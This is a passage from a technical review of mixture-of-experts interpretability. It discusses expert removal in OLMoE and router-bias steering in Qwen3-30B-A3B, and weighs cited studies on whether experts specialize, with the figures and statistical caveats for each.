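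Removing experts gives another depth profile, with the largest effect in the last layer. Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight experts that OLMoE runs per token, one layer at a time. The average loss rose by less than 0.083 for each of the five layers they tested from 0 to 9, but by 0.431 for layer 15, the last. No later layer can compensate for experts removed there, and removing a single expert moved the residual stream 41 times as far in layer 15 as in layer 0. This looks more like GPT-2 Small, where the last MLP matters even though its most readable neuron doesn't. Removing experts layer by layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B would show whether the same model can be easiest to steer in its middle layers and easiest to damage in its last layer.

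### How much of the effect comes from extra weight

The bias also gives the forced expert more influence than usual. Qwen3-30B-A3B normally gives its top expert a weight of about 0.42. A bias of 8 raises the target's weight to about 0.96, which leaves about 0.04 for the other seven experts combined. In the clock-time test, a bias of 6 already made the target the top expert in every steered layer, yet raising the bias to 8 increased the clock-time probability from 0.139 to 0.457.

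Which experts are chosen clearly affects the output, at least when their weight is high. Athmaram and colleagues tested this separately from the effect of weight by setting the weight directly. At a weight of 0.42, the religion experts made religion words 3.45 times as likely as in the unsteered model, while random experts didn't raise the probability of those words at all. At a weight of 0.125, an equal share for each of the eight experts, the effect disappeared. Under full steering, random experts that matched the religion experts in how often they run, or in the length of their output vectors, had much less effect than the religion experts.

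The test doesn't show what happens at a natural weight, which is about 0.42. After the experimenter sets the target expert's weight, the model rescales all eight weights to sum to one, so a setting of 0.42 became 0.55 and a setting of 0.125 became 0.27. The natural weight falls between 0.55, which had a clear effect, and 0.27, which had none. The estimate of 3.45 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.44 to 9.82, and the second word list showed no clear effect at the same weight.

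Steering had no reliable effect on six of the nine topics tested (medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time). Religion and money responded strongly, and law responded weakly. Neither the rarity of a topic's words nor their distinctiveness explained the difference. Some paths also made words from other topics more likely. For example, the nature path raised the probability of religion words and lowered that of nature words, so part of the religion result may reflect how easily this model drifts towards religious vocabulary. That can't be the whole explanation, because the religion path raised religion words the most.

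The results also vary between models:

| Model | Topics with their own path (of six) | Religion words, relative to random path |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 | 7.1× |
| OLMoE | 6 | 1.3× |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 3.2× |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5 | 0.2× |

Athmaram and colleagues count the DeepSeek-V2-Lite result as no effect. They conclude that steering depends on whether a topic has its own path, but their figures don't support this. OLMoE has a separate path for each of the six topics and hardly responds to steering, while Qwen1.5-MoE separates only three and responds more.

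The same bias can also have different effects in different models. OLMoE doesn't rescale the weights of its selected experts, so the bias raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98, and the format test failed. When Athmaram and colleagues kept the total at its usual level, the share of digits rose from 0.04 to 0.28, but only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

### Geometry, topology and specialist experts

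These experiments bear on a dispute about whether experts specialize in any meaningful sense. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that specialization comes from the geometry of the residual stream. A router is a linear map, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. In its simplest form, the argument is

‖R h₁ − R h₂‖ ≤ ‖R‖ ‖h₁ − h₂‖

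where R is the router's matrix, h₁ and h₂ are two tokens' vectors, and ‖R‖ is the most that R can lengthen any vector. The inequality works in only one direction. Wang and colleagues call similar vectors "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but their own measurements show that very different vectors sometimes get similar scores.

They also argue that the resulting patterns are hard for people to interpret. They had 60 models write solutions to 30 competition problems, then passed the solutions through three MoE models. When two of the 60 models solved the same problem, their solutions used sets of experts that overlapped by about 60%, roughly the same as when one model solved different problems. Routing may therefore depend as much on how a solution is written as on the problem it solves.

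Late layers were especially hard to interpret in gpt-oss-20b. They used almost the same experts for an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon while the model read its input, but the choice of experts diverged once the model began writing an answer. Wang and colleagues suspect the overlap comes from this model's fixed way of starting its responses, and a model without a fixed opening showed no comparable overlap. A depth trend measured only on prompts could therefore be misleading.

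The geometric argument explains why a router picks an expert. It fits Du and colleagues' finding that router scores contain information about correctness but pass little of it on, since the scores would get that information from the stream. The argument leaves open whether the choice of expert affects the output. When Athmaram and colleagues changed the choice without changing the vector the router reads, the output changed.

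A separate objection is that routing design hardly affects model quality. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small models with five routing topologies, or ways of sending tokens to experts. For example, one picks 12 experts at once, and another picks 4 experts three times in a row. Across 15 runs, perplexity stayed between 33.9 and 34.7. It was 35.0 for routers with frozen random settings and 36.0 when a fixed rule that ignores meaning assigned the experts. A standard linear router did somewhat better than all of them, at 32.8.

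Larger models may differ. The experts also trained under each routing scheme, so they could adapt to whatever tokens they received, and the results give little evidence about switching experts in a finished model. In their companion study of these small models, Ternovtsii and Bilak steered tokens towards an expert for words such as "before" and "after", which raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Blocking a time expert lowered that probability by 34%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. That control is weak, because a random expert out of 1,024 would rarely have run. Rewriting the output of an expert for place names gave more convincing evidence, since it cut the probability of such words by 46% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on others.

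Herbst and colleagues make the strongest case for specialists. They labelled experts and wrote sentences in which a labelled expert should promote a particular word, such as "room" after "the elephant in the". In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to that word in its layer. They call this causal evidence, but they measured contributions without changing any. OLMoE, the model they used, runs only eight experts per token, so any selected expert that favours the word at all will be in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the labelled expert went unused 80% of the time, which is no better than the 87.5% expected if the router used all 64 experts equally. The router did consistently select the expert on the sentences written for it, which is the informative result.

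If a model relies on specialist experts, removing one should harm that specialist's task more than removing a comparable expert does. Athmaram and colleagues tested this on 64 religion prompts by removing one expert the model had chosen. The probability of religion words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than in the control, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 0.62 to a rise of 0.04. Other experts may compensate for a single missing one, so a better test would remove the whole path.
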